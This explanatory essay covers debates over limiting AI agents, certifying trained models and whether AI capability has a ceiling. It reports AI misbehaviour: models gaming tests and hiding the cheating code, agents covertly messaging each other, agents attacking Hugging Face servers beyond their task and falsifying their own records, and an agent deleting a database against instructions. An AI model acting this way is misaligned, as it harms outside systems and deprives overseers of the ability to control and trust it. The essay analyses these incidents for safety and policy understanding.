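In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein and colleagues informally describe superintelligence as a system whose cognitive ability surpasses that of large organisations of humans, and they do not make goals part of that description. But the theoretical upper end of their scale is Universal AI, developed by co-author Marcus Hutter, which combines an ideal predictor with a rule for choosing the actions predicted to bring the most reward. The predictor is complete without the rule, so great cognitive ability does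 not require agency. The rule is also short, which makes agency easy to add once the predictor exists.

Bengio and colleagues reply that preventing this requires laws, guardrails and tight security around the system. They could add that an agent built this way would be safer than today's, since its goal would be written in code that people can read and the Predictor could check each action. Both advantages depend on who runs the system. Someone who stole the model could leave out the check, just as a programmer could change "display" back to "execute" in Karnofsky's tool.

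### What restraint costs

If agents outcompete tools, as Branwen argues, a company that limits its AI will lose business. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) answers that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety, because the honesty that makes the system's predictions useful also makes deception very unlikely. That may be true of predictions, but customers who buy agents want work done for them, and an accurate forecast doesn't do that work.

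A guardrail can also block harmless actions. If a company's agents take a million harmless actions a day and the guardrail wrongly blocks one in a thousand, staff would have to review a thousand false alarms every day. They would be tempted to raise the threshold or approve actions without looking. Microsoft's draft openly accepts a similar drawback, which is that a model that follows it will sometimes fail at jobs that a less scrupulous rival completes.

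Genewein and colleagues expect such pressures to grow. If AI makes most cognitive work cheap, the tasks that still need people will delay everything else, so companies will have more reason to automate those tasks too. Approving an AI's actions is one such task. By Amdahl's law, it will slow the work by a larger factor as agents get faster.

Aguirre thinks the tradeoff is worthwhile because tools could provide most of what people want from AI, including better medicine and faster science. Scientist AI will be an early test of this claim once a working version can be compared with agents on the same research problems.

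### Developers who refuse the limit

A limit that most developers accept may still fail if one developer refuses it. LawZero's guardrail can only check the agents of companies that install it, Microsoft's code applies only to Microsoft's models, and an American law would not bind a laboratory in China. Bengio and colleagues agree that competition between companies and between countries favours more autonomous AI, and they see global coordination as the only solution. They hope that governments will find it easier to agree on limits if safer systems can provide many of the same benefits.

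Aguirre proposes enforcing limits through the specialised chips used for advanced AI. Only a handful of companies make them, so governments could check their use through those companies and have limits built into the chips. This is more enforceable than a promise, but a cap on computing power would have to keep falling. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result to about a third each year. If that continued for five years, a developer could stay under a fixed cap and still train a model that would have needed 243 times as much computing power at the start. They also calculate that computing work costing $1 billion today could cost about $250,000 in six years, even if costs fell more slowly than prices have recently, so more developers would be able to ignore a limit.

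Aguirre also argues that agreeing to limits is in countries' own interests, because superhuman AI would take power away from whoever built it. Bengio and colleagues call for precaution because the harm could be extreme and nobody knows how likely it is. Both arguments should persuade a government that takes loss of control seriously. But a government that expects ordinary controls to hold, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, would see much less reason to give up an advantage over its rivals.

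## Can engineers specify and verify the limits of a trained model?

People can rely on a limit on AI only to the extent that evidence shows the system keeps to it. Microsoft's draft code requires a model to fail a task rather than break the rules, but Microsoft would still have to show that a model trained on the code does so. Makers of aircraft and nuclear reactors have to produce such evidence before anyone may use their products. AI developers can't yet produce it for a language model, and people disagree about how much that matters.

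### How engineers show that a machine is safe

Conventional certification starts by defining failure, listing the conditions the machine will meet and setting an acceptable failure rate based on the possible harm. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reviews how this works in aviation, nuclear power, rail and other industries. Aviation certification aims for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, and its standards require flight-critical software to give the same response to the same input every time.

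Nobody could confirm a failure rate of one in a billion hours by flying. As a rule of thumb, n trials without a failure show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3/n, so it would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. The 100 or so real approaches in the tests of an automatic landing system would by themselves show only that it fails less than about 3% of the time, while the FAA's limit is one in a million.

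Engineers fill the gap with their knowledge of how the system works. They have equations for the aircraft and statistics on the wind, so they can simulate millions of landings and check the simulation against the real flights. They can also calculate how much a backup helps. If two independent parts each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour only about once in ten billion hours.

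Developers of a trained model have little of this knowledge. Nobody can identify the numbers inside the model that make it follow a rule such as "never delete customer records".

| Step | Automatic landing system | Agent built on a trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Define failure | Touching down outside a set area | Often unclear, since a correct result may come from a forbidden shortcut |
| List the conditions | Winds, weights and runway slopes | Any web page, program or instruction |
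| Connect each requirement to the design | Engineers trace it to parts and code | No equivalent yet |
| Estimate rare failures | Simulation and known failure rates of parts | Tests on sample tasks, with no trusted way to extend them to other tasks |
| Analyse hazards | Work out how each fault could cause an accident | Possible for the whole system, but not inside the model |
| Approve changes | New evidence for each new version | New tests, though the agent's surroundings also keep changing |

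In classical engineering, reliability is the probability that a system works without failure for a set period under set conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that nobody can yet calculate this probability for AI agents, because there is no agreed definition of failure, no known distribution of tasks and no fixed set of conditions. They think researchers should measure what they can in the meantime, as software engineers counted defects long before they had mature theories of reliability.

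Fail-safes are also harder to design for trained models, because a fail-safe usually responds to a malfunction, such as a lost radio signal, and a model may produce a false statement while working normally. In *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, Sinha (2026) objects to calling a model's false statements "hallucinations" because the model performs exactly the same operation when it produces a true one.

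Hazard analysis carries over better because analysts don't need to know how the model works internally. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies a method from safety-critical engineering that represents people and machines as one control structure. Analysts ask what would happen if a particular command came at the wrong time or never came. For an agent that pays suppliers, they might discover that staff have a day to cancel a payment but nobody reads the alerts at weekends. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) recommends combining this analysis with tests of the model and rechecking the safeguards over time, because ordinary variations in daily work can gradually weaken them.

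### Whether a model's makers need to understand it

In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website of their book, Yudkowsky and Soares write that "AIs are grown, not crafted". They conclude that developers cannot make an AI docile just by wanting it to be. One of their examples is Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When users asked it for programs that would pass certain tests, it sometimes wrote code that just returned the expected answers, and sometimes changed the tests. Anthropic reported this behavior, and users complained that the model had put some of the cheating code in other files, where they were less likely to notice it. Yudkowsky and Soares blame training that rewards undetected cheating. On this view, developers discover a model's limits only after training it, and sometimes only after releasing it.

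In August 2026, OpenAI reported a similar problem in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*. The company trains some agents to share a task and send each other messages. It wrote that agents without permission to communicate had also begun leaving each other notes, and did so more often as one training run went on. OpenAI believes the habit spread from the shared tasks, but it observed this while training a model for other purposes, so the evidence doesn't isolate the cause. The agents may instead have been getting better at finding any route to a high score. A controlled experiment would train two copies of a model identically except for the shared tasks, then compare them.

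The opposing view is that people have often used things safely before they understood them. Doctors have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s and still don't fully understand how they work, so they control the dose and monitor the patient. Engineers fitted steam boilers with safety valves long before physicists worked out thermodynamics. Airlines depend on pilots, whose decisions nobody can trace to particular brain cells, and manage the risk with licences, checklists and a second pilot. Engineers could likewise verify the parts around a model without explaining the model itself. For example, an auditor can confirm from a list of permissions that a payments agent has no access to the payroll.

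These comparisons are limited because a boiler does not try to get around its safety valve, while an AI agent might. Training on hard problems produces agents that try another approach when one fails, and they may treat a safety barrier as another obstacle to work around. Pilots are a closer comparison, since a pilot could also get around an aircraft's controls. But employers have long experience of judging people, and two pilots rarely have all the same faults, whereas two copies of a model do.

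### Testing for reliability

Developers can measure how dependable a model is even if they don't understand it. Researchers use the term "capability-reliability gap" for the difference between what a system can sometimes do and what it does dependably. Rabanser and colleagues, two of whom wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The oldest dated from early 2024, and the newest included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

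The team tested agents on two sets of tasks. The first was 165 questions that require web searches and work with files, taken from GAIA, a test for general assistants. The second came from τ-bench, in which an agent handles requests from simulated airline customers. Earlier researchers had found mistakes in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the team used the other 26. The agents attempted every task five times. The team also reworded the requests, changed data formats and made the agents' tools fail at random, then calculated 12 measures in four groups.

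| Group | What the measures cover | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, kinds of action, order of actions and cost | Low for outcomes in every model; the kinds of action varied less than their order |
| Robustness | Accuracy after tool faults, changes of format and rewording | High after faults and changes of format, but uneven after rewording |
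| Predictability | Whether an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate and separates its successes from its failures | The match improved; the separation generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA |
| Safety | How often an agent breaks a rule, and how serious the results are | Recent models broke fewer rules; wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation |

The consistency measure can distinguish between agents with the same average success rate. An agent that succeeds in a share p of its attempts at a task scores (2p − 1)² for that task. Suppose one agent always succeeds at the same 60 tasks out of 100 and always fails at the rest, while another has a 60% chance of success at every task. Both have the same accuracy, but the first scores 1 on every task and the second scores only (2 × 0.6 − 1)², or 0.04. A company could give the first agent the 60 tasks it can do,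 but it would have to check all of the second agent's work.

Over the 24 months, accuracy rose steadily on both sets of tasks, but overall reliability improved only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench, where an agent has a limited set of possible actions, and hardly at all on GAIA. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so.

One objection is that the gap will close by itself, since an agent that never made mistakes would also be perfectly reliable. Rabanser and colleagues accept this but reply that current agents are far from perfect and that people keep moving on to harder tasks. They tested agents on only two sets of tasks, used one program to run the agents on each set, and relied on another AI model to judge safety. Commercial coding agents might do better than the agents they tested.

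The team recommends stricter requirements for agents with more autonomy. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be useful to someone who checks its work, but unacceptable if it works alone. They cite a coding agent from the company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. Instructions can make such an action less likely, but removing the agent's permission to delete would be a much firmer limit.

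### Reliability over a long task

Small error rates matter more as tasks get longer. If each step succeeds with probability p, and failures are independent, the chance of completing n steps without a failure is pⁿ. At 99% per step, an agent has about a 37% chance of completing 100 steps. At 99.9%, the chance is about 90%. To keep that 90% chance over 1,000 steps, the agent would need a success rate of about 99.99% per step.

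This assumes that one uncorrected mistake ruins the task. Suppose the agent fails at 1% of steps, but a check catches 90% of the failures and the agent then corrects them. Only 0.1% of steps end in an uncorrected failure, so the chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. A check that caught 99% of failures would raise it to about 99%. Programmers' tests do much of this checking, which helps explain why agents have come to finish much longer software tasks than one would expect from their raw error rates.

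Checks help less when the checker makes the same mistakes as the agent. If an agent fails on 1% of steps, half of those failures come from misreading the instructions, and the checker is a copy of the same model that misreads them too, at least 0.5% of steps will contain uncorrected errors. The chance of completing 100 steps correctly is then at most about 61%. A check must also come before any action that people can't reverse, such as deleting a database that has no backup.

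Failures are not always independent. An agent that fails at 1% of steps on average might make all its mistakes in one run out of ten, after misunderstanding the task at the start. The other nine runs would have no errors, so the agent would complete about 90% of tasks without any checking. The average error rate alone cannot show whether an agent's errors cluster this way, which is a good reason to run the same task several times.

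The same arithmetic applies to breaking rules. If an agent has a one-in-10,000 chance of breaking a rule at each step, the chance that it does so at least once is about 1% over 100 steps and 63% over 10,000. Retrying after a failure makes the agent more likely to finish, but also gives it another opportunity to break a rule.

### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of a test in which AI agents made many long attempts at very hard tasks. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software, and each agent had to exploit a weakness in a particular program and retrieve a hidden piece of text as proof. OpenAI intended the agents to work alone and without internet access. But some of the tasks were impossible because the weakness could not be exploited. OpenAI says 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models.

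On 8 July, agents stuck on such tasks found a way to exchange messages through software they all used. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, reports that about 1,200 agents took part. They had sent more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, and one agent gave others hundreds of assignments. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, where they ran commands on dozens of servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Agents later gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

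The agents already had a way to produce the hidden text, but they believed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained it. METR found that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the program did not check how the text was obtained, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

Some agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but joined it anyway. One noted that it should not harm real systems and paused, but carried on when another agent posted "GO". Others refused to take part, and some took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. Behaviour that varies this much between agents is hard to certify, even if most of them act well.

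Agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. An auditor who relied only on these records could have missed some of what the agents did.

METR's account has limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, and they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential details from the report, but METR says nothing removed was important to its conclusions, except where noted in the report.

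### A security failure or a failure of task limits

Many security specialists treat the attack as ordinary negligence, and OpenAI's account supports them. The company had not applied the protections it uses for customers. When it later added ChatGPT's usual software and instructions to a similar test, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell, in some cases by a hundredfold or more. OpenAI also says that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. One of its teams had noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that a security tool alerted the company on 27 June.

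In *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, Newport thinks the agents' dramatic written reasoning may be a story the model produced to fit its outputs, using themes from its training text. That is a good reason not to infer malice from the transcripts. But the agents' actions are also evidence, and they did enter another company's servers.

People who worry about alignment stress that the assigned task did not keep the agents within bounds. OpenAI had tested the barrier around them, but they got through it by combining previously unknown flaws. An engineer can check a barrier against known weaknesses, but that gives less assurance when the component inside can find new ones. Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) describes three incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models. In one, a Claude agent manipulated people during a cybersecurity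 test that the UK's AI Security Institute had permitted.

The two explanations are compatible. Better security would probably have stopped this attack, and the agents still went beyond their task. The disagreement is mainly about whether security can keep up. In *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, Schneier calls attempts at control futile and wants policy to concentrate on defence. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) write in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that much of the AI safety community expects such incidents to become more damaging as agents learn to reason covertly. Monitoring their written reasoning would then help much less.

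Kapoor and Narayanan take a position between these groups. They think known methods would have prevented the attack, but they don't consider the control of AI agents a solved problem and call for research into better methods. They now ask for more than they did in their 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, where they argued that people could stay in control without technical breakthroughs. They also admit that they paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They still think the attack gives their view some support, because the agents were bad at hiding their traces and attracted wide attention while still far from causing serious harm.

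The hundredfold improvement supports the case for external controls, but it is well short of what aviation requires. If one run in ten attacked outside systems without the protections, one in a thousand might still do so with them, or about 20 in 20,000 runs. OpenAI also based its claim about monitoring on an attack it already knew about, which is an easier test than an unfamiliar attack.

OpenAI now rewards models in training for recognising a broken task and stopping safely, because the agents in July rarely gave up, even on impossible tasks. This resembles the landing system's rule for abandoning an approach. OpenAI has also told staff to pause an activity after a severe alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In late August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller models. Holding the run is like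 certification in that it requires evidence before the work goes ahead, but OpenAI decides for itself how much evidence is enough.

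## Is there a ceiling on what AI can do?

An agent can be too unreliable to certify and still be extremely capable. People who expect AI's capability to level off make several separate arguments, so evidence against one may not weaken the others. Some say that the idea of a machine more intelligent than humans has no clear meaning. Others accept the idea but think people already perform close to the limit in many fields, which would leave AI little room to do better. A more practical argument is that AI will keep failing at ordinary work, however well it does on tests.

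### Whether "more intelligent than humans" means anything

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized" because they reject the idea of ranking species on a single scale of intelligence.

The AI Futures Project, the research group behind *AI 2027*, replied with a joke paper from 1 April 2017, *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, in which Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues "proved" in seven ways that no machine could be larger than a human. One of their proofs is that "human-level largeness" has no meaning, because it could refer to height, weight, volume or the logarithm of girth multiplied by the square of height, and any machine will be larger than people on some measures and smaller on others. The group's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* adds the example of a snake 40 feet long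 and six inches wide, which is hard to rank against a person. But a jumbo jet is plainly larger than a person, and Mozart was plainly more intelligent than a tree shrew, even if nobody can say whether he was more intelligent than Einstein.

The reply works because a comparison needs no single scale when one side wins on every measure. Suppose an AI system beats the best people at 90 tasks out of 100 and loses at the other ten. Whether it is more capable overall depends on how much weight each task gets. If it wins at all 100, it is more capable under any weighting. "Superintelligence" therefore clearly applies to a system that wins at everything, but its meaning is disputed for systems that fall short of that. The AI systems of 2026 were still a disputed case, since the same generation of models that settled famous mathematical problems failed at more than half of a sample of freelance jobs.

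The parody by Garfinkel and his co-authors also argues that a human and a machine together will always be larger than the machine alone. This closely resembles Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI is not more intelligent, in any useful sense, than people who have its help. The argument is trivially true of size but can be false of ability, because a person may make the team worse than the machine alone, as happened when human mistakes began to decide games of advanced chess.

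But the joke does not address Narayanan and Kapoor's main reason for avoiding the word, which is that they care about power. A jumbo jet is much larger than its pilot, but the pilot still flies it. The AI Futures Project is unsure how much this part of the dispute matters, since Narayanan and Kapoor agree that dangerously capable AI is worth discussing.

Unlike size, ability has a maximum for some tasks. A child can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, and no superintelligence could do better. The more important question is how many useful tasks have such a maximum.

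### Whether people already forecast as well as anyone can

Some events are partly a matter of chance, so even an ideal forecaster would often be wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor call the unavoidable part of a forecaster's error "irreducible error" and believe that people in many fields are already close to this limit. Based on this belief, they predicted in 2025 that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans worked in teams with simple automated tools. They also predicted that it would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests.

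The AI Futures Project accepts that forecasting has a limit but sees no reason for the limit to be at the human level. The best human performance has kept improving. An observer in 1980 would have taken professional pundits as the limit. By 2010 it would have been the "superforecasters", a small group of unusually accurate people whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock identified, and by 2020, teams of superforecasters. The project concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor chose their example well, because forecasting is more likely to be near its limit than, say, energy generation.

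ForecastBench, a continuing test run by Tetlock's Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, explains its scoring. A forecaster who is always certain and always right scores 100, and one who gives every event a 50% chance scores 50. This matches the formula

score = 100 × (1 − √B),

where B is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. In October 2026 the typical superforecaster had 68.9, the best specialised AI systems 68.8, ordinary people 62.8 and general chatbots a little over 61.

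These scores do not show how close anyone is to the limit. Suppose every question were about an event with a true chance of 70%. The best possible forecaster would answer 70% each time, so B would be 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21, and the score would be only about 54. A superforecaster's 68.9 could therefore be close to the best possible score on the ForecastBench questions, or well below it. The only practical way to find out is to see whether anything overtakes the superforecasters and stays ahead.

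AI has likely caught up with the best human forecasters. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above them on prediction-market questions, which often concern unusual events and require judgement. In September, for the first time, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and programs, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026).

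Metaculus, the forecasting website that runs the Cup, also sets a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the results so far. A score of zero would mean the teams did equally well.

| Season | Bots' average score per question against the professionals | Was the professionals' lead statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
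| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

If the teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap of 0.26 or more about 94% of the time. But those two figures imply a margin of error of about six points either way, so one team could have been clearly better without the contest results showing it. When Wilson ranked every professional and bot individually, people took the top four places. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by about 12 points.

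A tie does not yet refute the prediction, because both sides would expect one at this stage. Improving AI systems will draw level with people and then stop if people are near the limit, or pass them if they are not. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction would fail if AI kept a clear lead over well-equipped teams on geopolitical questions, but none of these contests tests exactly that. The Metaculus Cup covers a wide variety of events. Many ForecastBench questions come automatically from economic and financial data, which suits software, and the superforecasters in its comparison last made predictions in 2024, on a different set of questions. The Forecasting Research Institute adjusts for difficulty but says the adjustment becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

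The way AI caught up nevertheless weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that human slowness matters in chess but not in most other fields. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, thinks it matters in forecasting too. He is a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, and a year earlier he had written that language models could not compete with the best people. He now says that people often rely on judgement because a proper analysis would take too long, whereas a language model can do a week of his research in half an hour. For one question, his company's system read election results in Amharic from documents published by Ethiopia's election board. But he compares AI's recent tournament successes to exhibition matches, and he still sees AI forecasters misapply probability and be overconfident in their reasoning.

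Evidence from markets fits the idea of a limit better. On its market questions, ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price, which anyone can copy. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) checked the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August and found that none had clearly beaten the price, after allowing for the number of comparisons. The superforecasters and a Cassi system came closest. Perhaps the prices already reflected nearly everything anyone could know, or perhaps the leading forecasters mostly stayed close to them. Harford likewise reports that AI predicts interest rate decisions no better or worse than markets do.

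People seem to leave more room for improvement in some other fields. In *I tested an AI startup that claimed it could beat Wall Street*, Roberts (2026) compared an AI system's predictions of company earnings with Wall Street's estimates, and the AI did better in 40 of 50 cases. If each comparison were an independent coin toss, a result at least that good would happen about once in 84,000 tries. This is little evidence about elections, and analysts may not be making their most accurate guess, because companies like to announce results that beat the estimates. Still, experienced, well-paid people were apparently not near the limit here.

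Decision-makers also need answers to questions that these contests don't test. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) believes AI now equals or beats the best people on traditional questions, such as whether a party will win an election. He wants researchers to find out how well it handles conditional questions, such as how that party's victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. These forecasts are harder to score because the party either wins or loses, so researchers can't observe the market under both results. A government choosing a policy depends mainly on conditional forecasts, so a system could lead every tournament and still have no proven advantage on the forecasts the government needs most.

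### Persuasion when people have something to lose

Narayanan and Kapoor limited their prediction about persuasion to people acting against their own interests because participants in most experiments have little to lose. They criticise the tests in a 2024 Google DeepMind paper, *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*. In some of these, people talked to an AI and then only had to say whether they believed a claim. In others, the most they could lose was a £20 bonus, which would go to charity, and many people give to charity anyway.

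The same criticism applies to some of the best-known experiments of 2025. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi and colleagues) describes online debates in which people argued against either another person or GPT-4. When the model was given basic personal details about its opponent, it was more persuasive than people were. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg and colleagues) measured how far the opinions of nearly 77,000 people moved after they discussed political issues with language models. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Both experiments measured opinions, and the participants lost nothing by changing their minds.

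In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025), Schoenegger and colleagues paid participants more for correct quiz answers while either a person or a language model tried to steer their answers by text chat. The human persuaders also earned money for succeeding. The model was more effective than the human persuaders at steering participants towards both right and wrong answers, and those who followed its false advice earned less.

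This is evidence against the prediction, but it is an imperfect test. The human persuaders were not trained salespeople or negotiators. The losses were small, and the participants did not knowingly act against their interests, since they thought they were getting help with a quiz. Fraud victims are in much the same position, so the result is relevant to scams. It is weaker evidence on whether an AI could persuade an engineer to disable a safety system that the engineer understands. A closer test would compare a model with professional salespeople and let participants lose a sum they cared about, though an ethics committee might not allow large losses.

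AI could also do great damage without being unusually persuasive. Suppose a human fraudster deceives one person in 1,000 and can talk to 20 people a day, so he finds a victim about every 50 days. A system with the same skill that held a million conversations a day would find 1,000 victims a day. A ceiling on how persuasive AI can be in a single conversation would not limit the total number of victims, which depends on who can run such a system and how well banks and telephone companies block it.

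### Test scores and paid work

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt AI's ability to do ordinary work partly because doing a job differs from passing a test. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, which mostly rewards recall of legal knowledge, something language models do well. Preparing a court filing is much harder to score automatically because it involves strategy on which good lawyers disagree. Their Knight First Amendment Institute essay concludes that the tasks researchers find easiest to measure tend to be the least like professional work. They say someone has to build an application and try it with professionals in realistic conditions to learn whether it is useful.

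This argument could hold even if AI gets very high test scores. In their joint essay for Asterisk, Narayanan, Kapoor and the *AI 2027* side agreed that by 2027 or 2028 a single AI system might outscore the best humans on every capability test that the leading companies were then citing, and that at the end of 2029 AI might still be unable to book a flight to Paris reliably on an ordinary website. A travel agent might choose an inconvenient departure time but would not book London by mistake, whereas an AI system might get stuck on the website, book nothing and then claim to have succeeded. The *AI 2027* side thought developers would probably fix such faults within ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor expected it to take much longer, and thought people would outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

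The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, is closer to real work than an exam is. They collected projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, in fields such as architecture, game development and video animation. An AI agent receives the same instructions and files the freelancer received. Human evaluators compare the two results, and the index is the percentage of projects on which they consider the agent's work at least as good. The best agent initially scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

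The rise is hard to reconcile with the view that success on tests does not carry over to paid work. It also left the best model failing on most of the projects, but a worker who fails most of the time can still be useful if failures are easy to spot. Suppose a project takes a person ten hours and checking an AI's attempt takes one. If the AI succeeds with probability p, trying it first takes an average of

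1 + (1 − p) × 10 hours.

If the AI succeeds 2.5% of the time, trying it first takes an average of 10.75 hours, longer than the 10 hours the work takes without it. At a 41.3% success rate, the average falls to about 6.9 hours, a saving of nearly a third. The break-even success rate is 10%, the ratio of checking time (one hour) to working time (10 hours). When checking takes almost as long as doing the work, as with a careful legal opinion, the AI would have to succeed nearly every time to save any time.

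The index leaves out an important part of employment. Its freelance projects come with written instructions and end with a delivery, and they do not require the agent to talk to the client or work in a team. Narayanan argued in September 2026 that people increasingly do the work between well-specified tasks. A rising score on the index cannot show whether AI can take over that work too.

METR, the organisation that investigated the attack on Hugging Face, measures a different quantity, the length of the tasks that AI can complete. It first times skilled people on a set of tasks, most of them in software, then has an AI agent attempt the same tasks. It fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time a person needs, which has the form

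chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/H)ᵏ).

Here t is the time a person takes to do the task, H is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and k determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR calls H the 50% time horizon. It measures how long tasks take a person rather than the agent's working time, and an agent may finish in minutes what takes a person hours.

The length of task a model can handle depends heavily on the success rate required. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, could complete tasks that take a skilled person 4 hours 49 minutes with 50% success, but only 27-minute tasks with 80% success. The longer estimate was very uncertain, with a range from under two hours to more than 20, because METR had few tasks of that length. By late 2026 the best agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day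 or more. That progress is evidence against a fixed ceiling on task length, but it is weak evidence about messier work, because METR's tasks have clear goals and mostly automatic scoring.

Both measures support the expectation that capability would keep rising. Neither contradicts the forecast about the flight to Paris, because rare failures have little effect on an average. An agent that booked 98 out of 100 flights correctly would score very well, but few travellers would let it buy their tickets without checking.

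### Whether proofs count as new science

The joint essay in Asterisk predicted that in early 2029 the world would probably look much as it did in 2025, and that AI would not be able to discover new science independently. The *AI 2027* side agreed only narrowly. Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI was 2030, and his two co-authors' medians were 2033 and 2035.

AI solved several famous problems in mathematics within about a year. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The company published the proof with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, followed in November. In December Anthropic published a five-page paper settling the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about certain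 operations on infinite-dimensional spaces. One of the company's internal models found the argument, and human researchers and proof-checking programs then confirmed it.

If mathematics counts as science and "independently" means finding the main argument without human help, the forecast failed more than two years early. The authors could defend it by reading "science" or "independently" more strictly. People still chose the problems, built and ran the systems, and recognised the results as important. Earlier mathematicians had also turned a vague curiosity into a precise conjecture, which is a great advantage to anyone trying to prove it. If the forecast requires AI to pick the question, carry out the research and explain why the answer matters, it is still open. But most readers in November 2025 would not have expected AI to settle the Riemann hypothesis within a year, so the stricter reading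 defends the forecast's wording better than the expectation behind it.

First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, measures AI's ability more systematically than a list of successes does. It tests AI on research problems that people have solved but not yet published, so a system cannot look up the answers. In June 2026 the best model solved six or seven of the ten problems in the second batch, according to Howlett's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (2026). First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) sets out the rules for the October round. Each system had one attempt at each problem, and about 30 expert referees graded the answers without knowing who had written them. The rules also limited the human proofs to 12 pages, so every problem was known to have a fairly short solution, whereas a researcher who chooses a new question does not know whether it has one.

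Mathematics may be unusually favourable to AI because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Suppose a system has a one-in-1,000 chance of finding a correct proof on each attempt. After 5,000 independent attempts, its chance of having found at least one is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰,

or about 99.3%. A program can discard the failures at little cost. Now suppose the check is less dependable and wrongly accepts 1% of bad answers. Among 5,000 attempts there would be about five correct answers and 50 false ones that passed, so fewer than one accepted answer in ten would be right. Even a rather weak system can make discoveries with a perfect checker, while a much better one may struggle with a poor checker.

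Unlike mathematics, most sciences have only unreliable or expensive ways to check results. A chemist cannot confirm that a new drug works by reading a description of it, and testing 5,000 candidates on patients would be unaffordable and unethical. Narayanan and Kapoor based their argument about discovery on this difference. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they said that new knowledge about medicine or economic policy would probably require experiments on people and organisations, and that societies should not allow AI developers to expand such experiments quickly. The mathematical results of 2026 do not contradict their argument.

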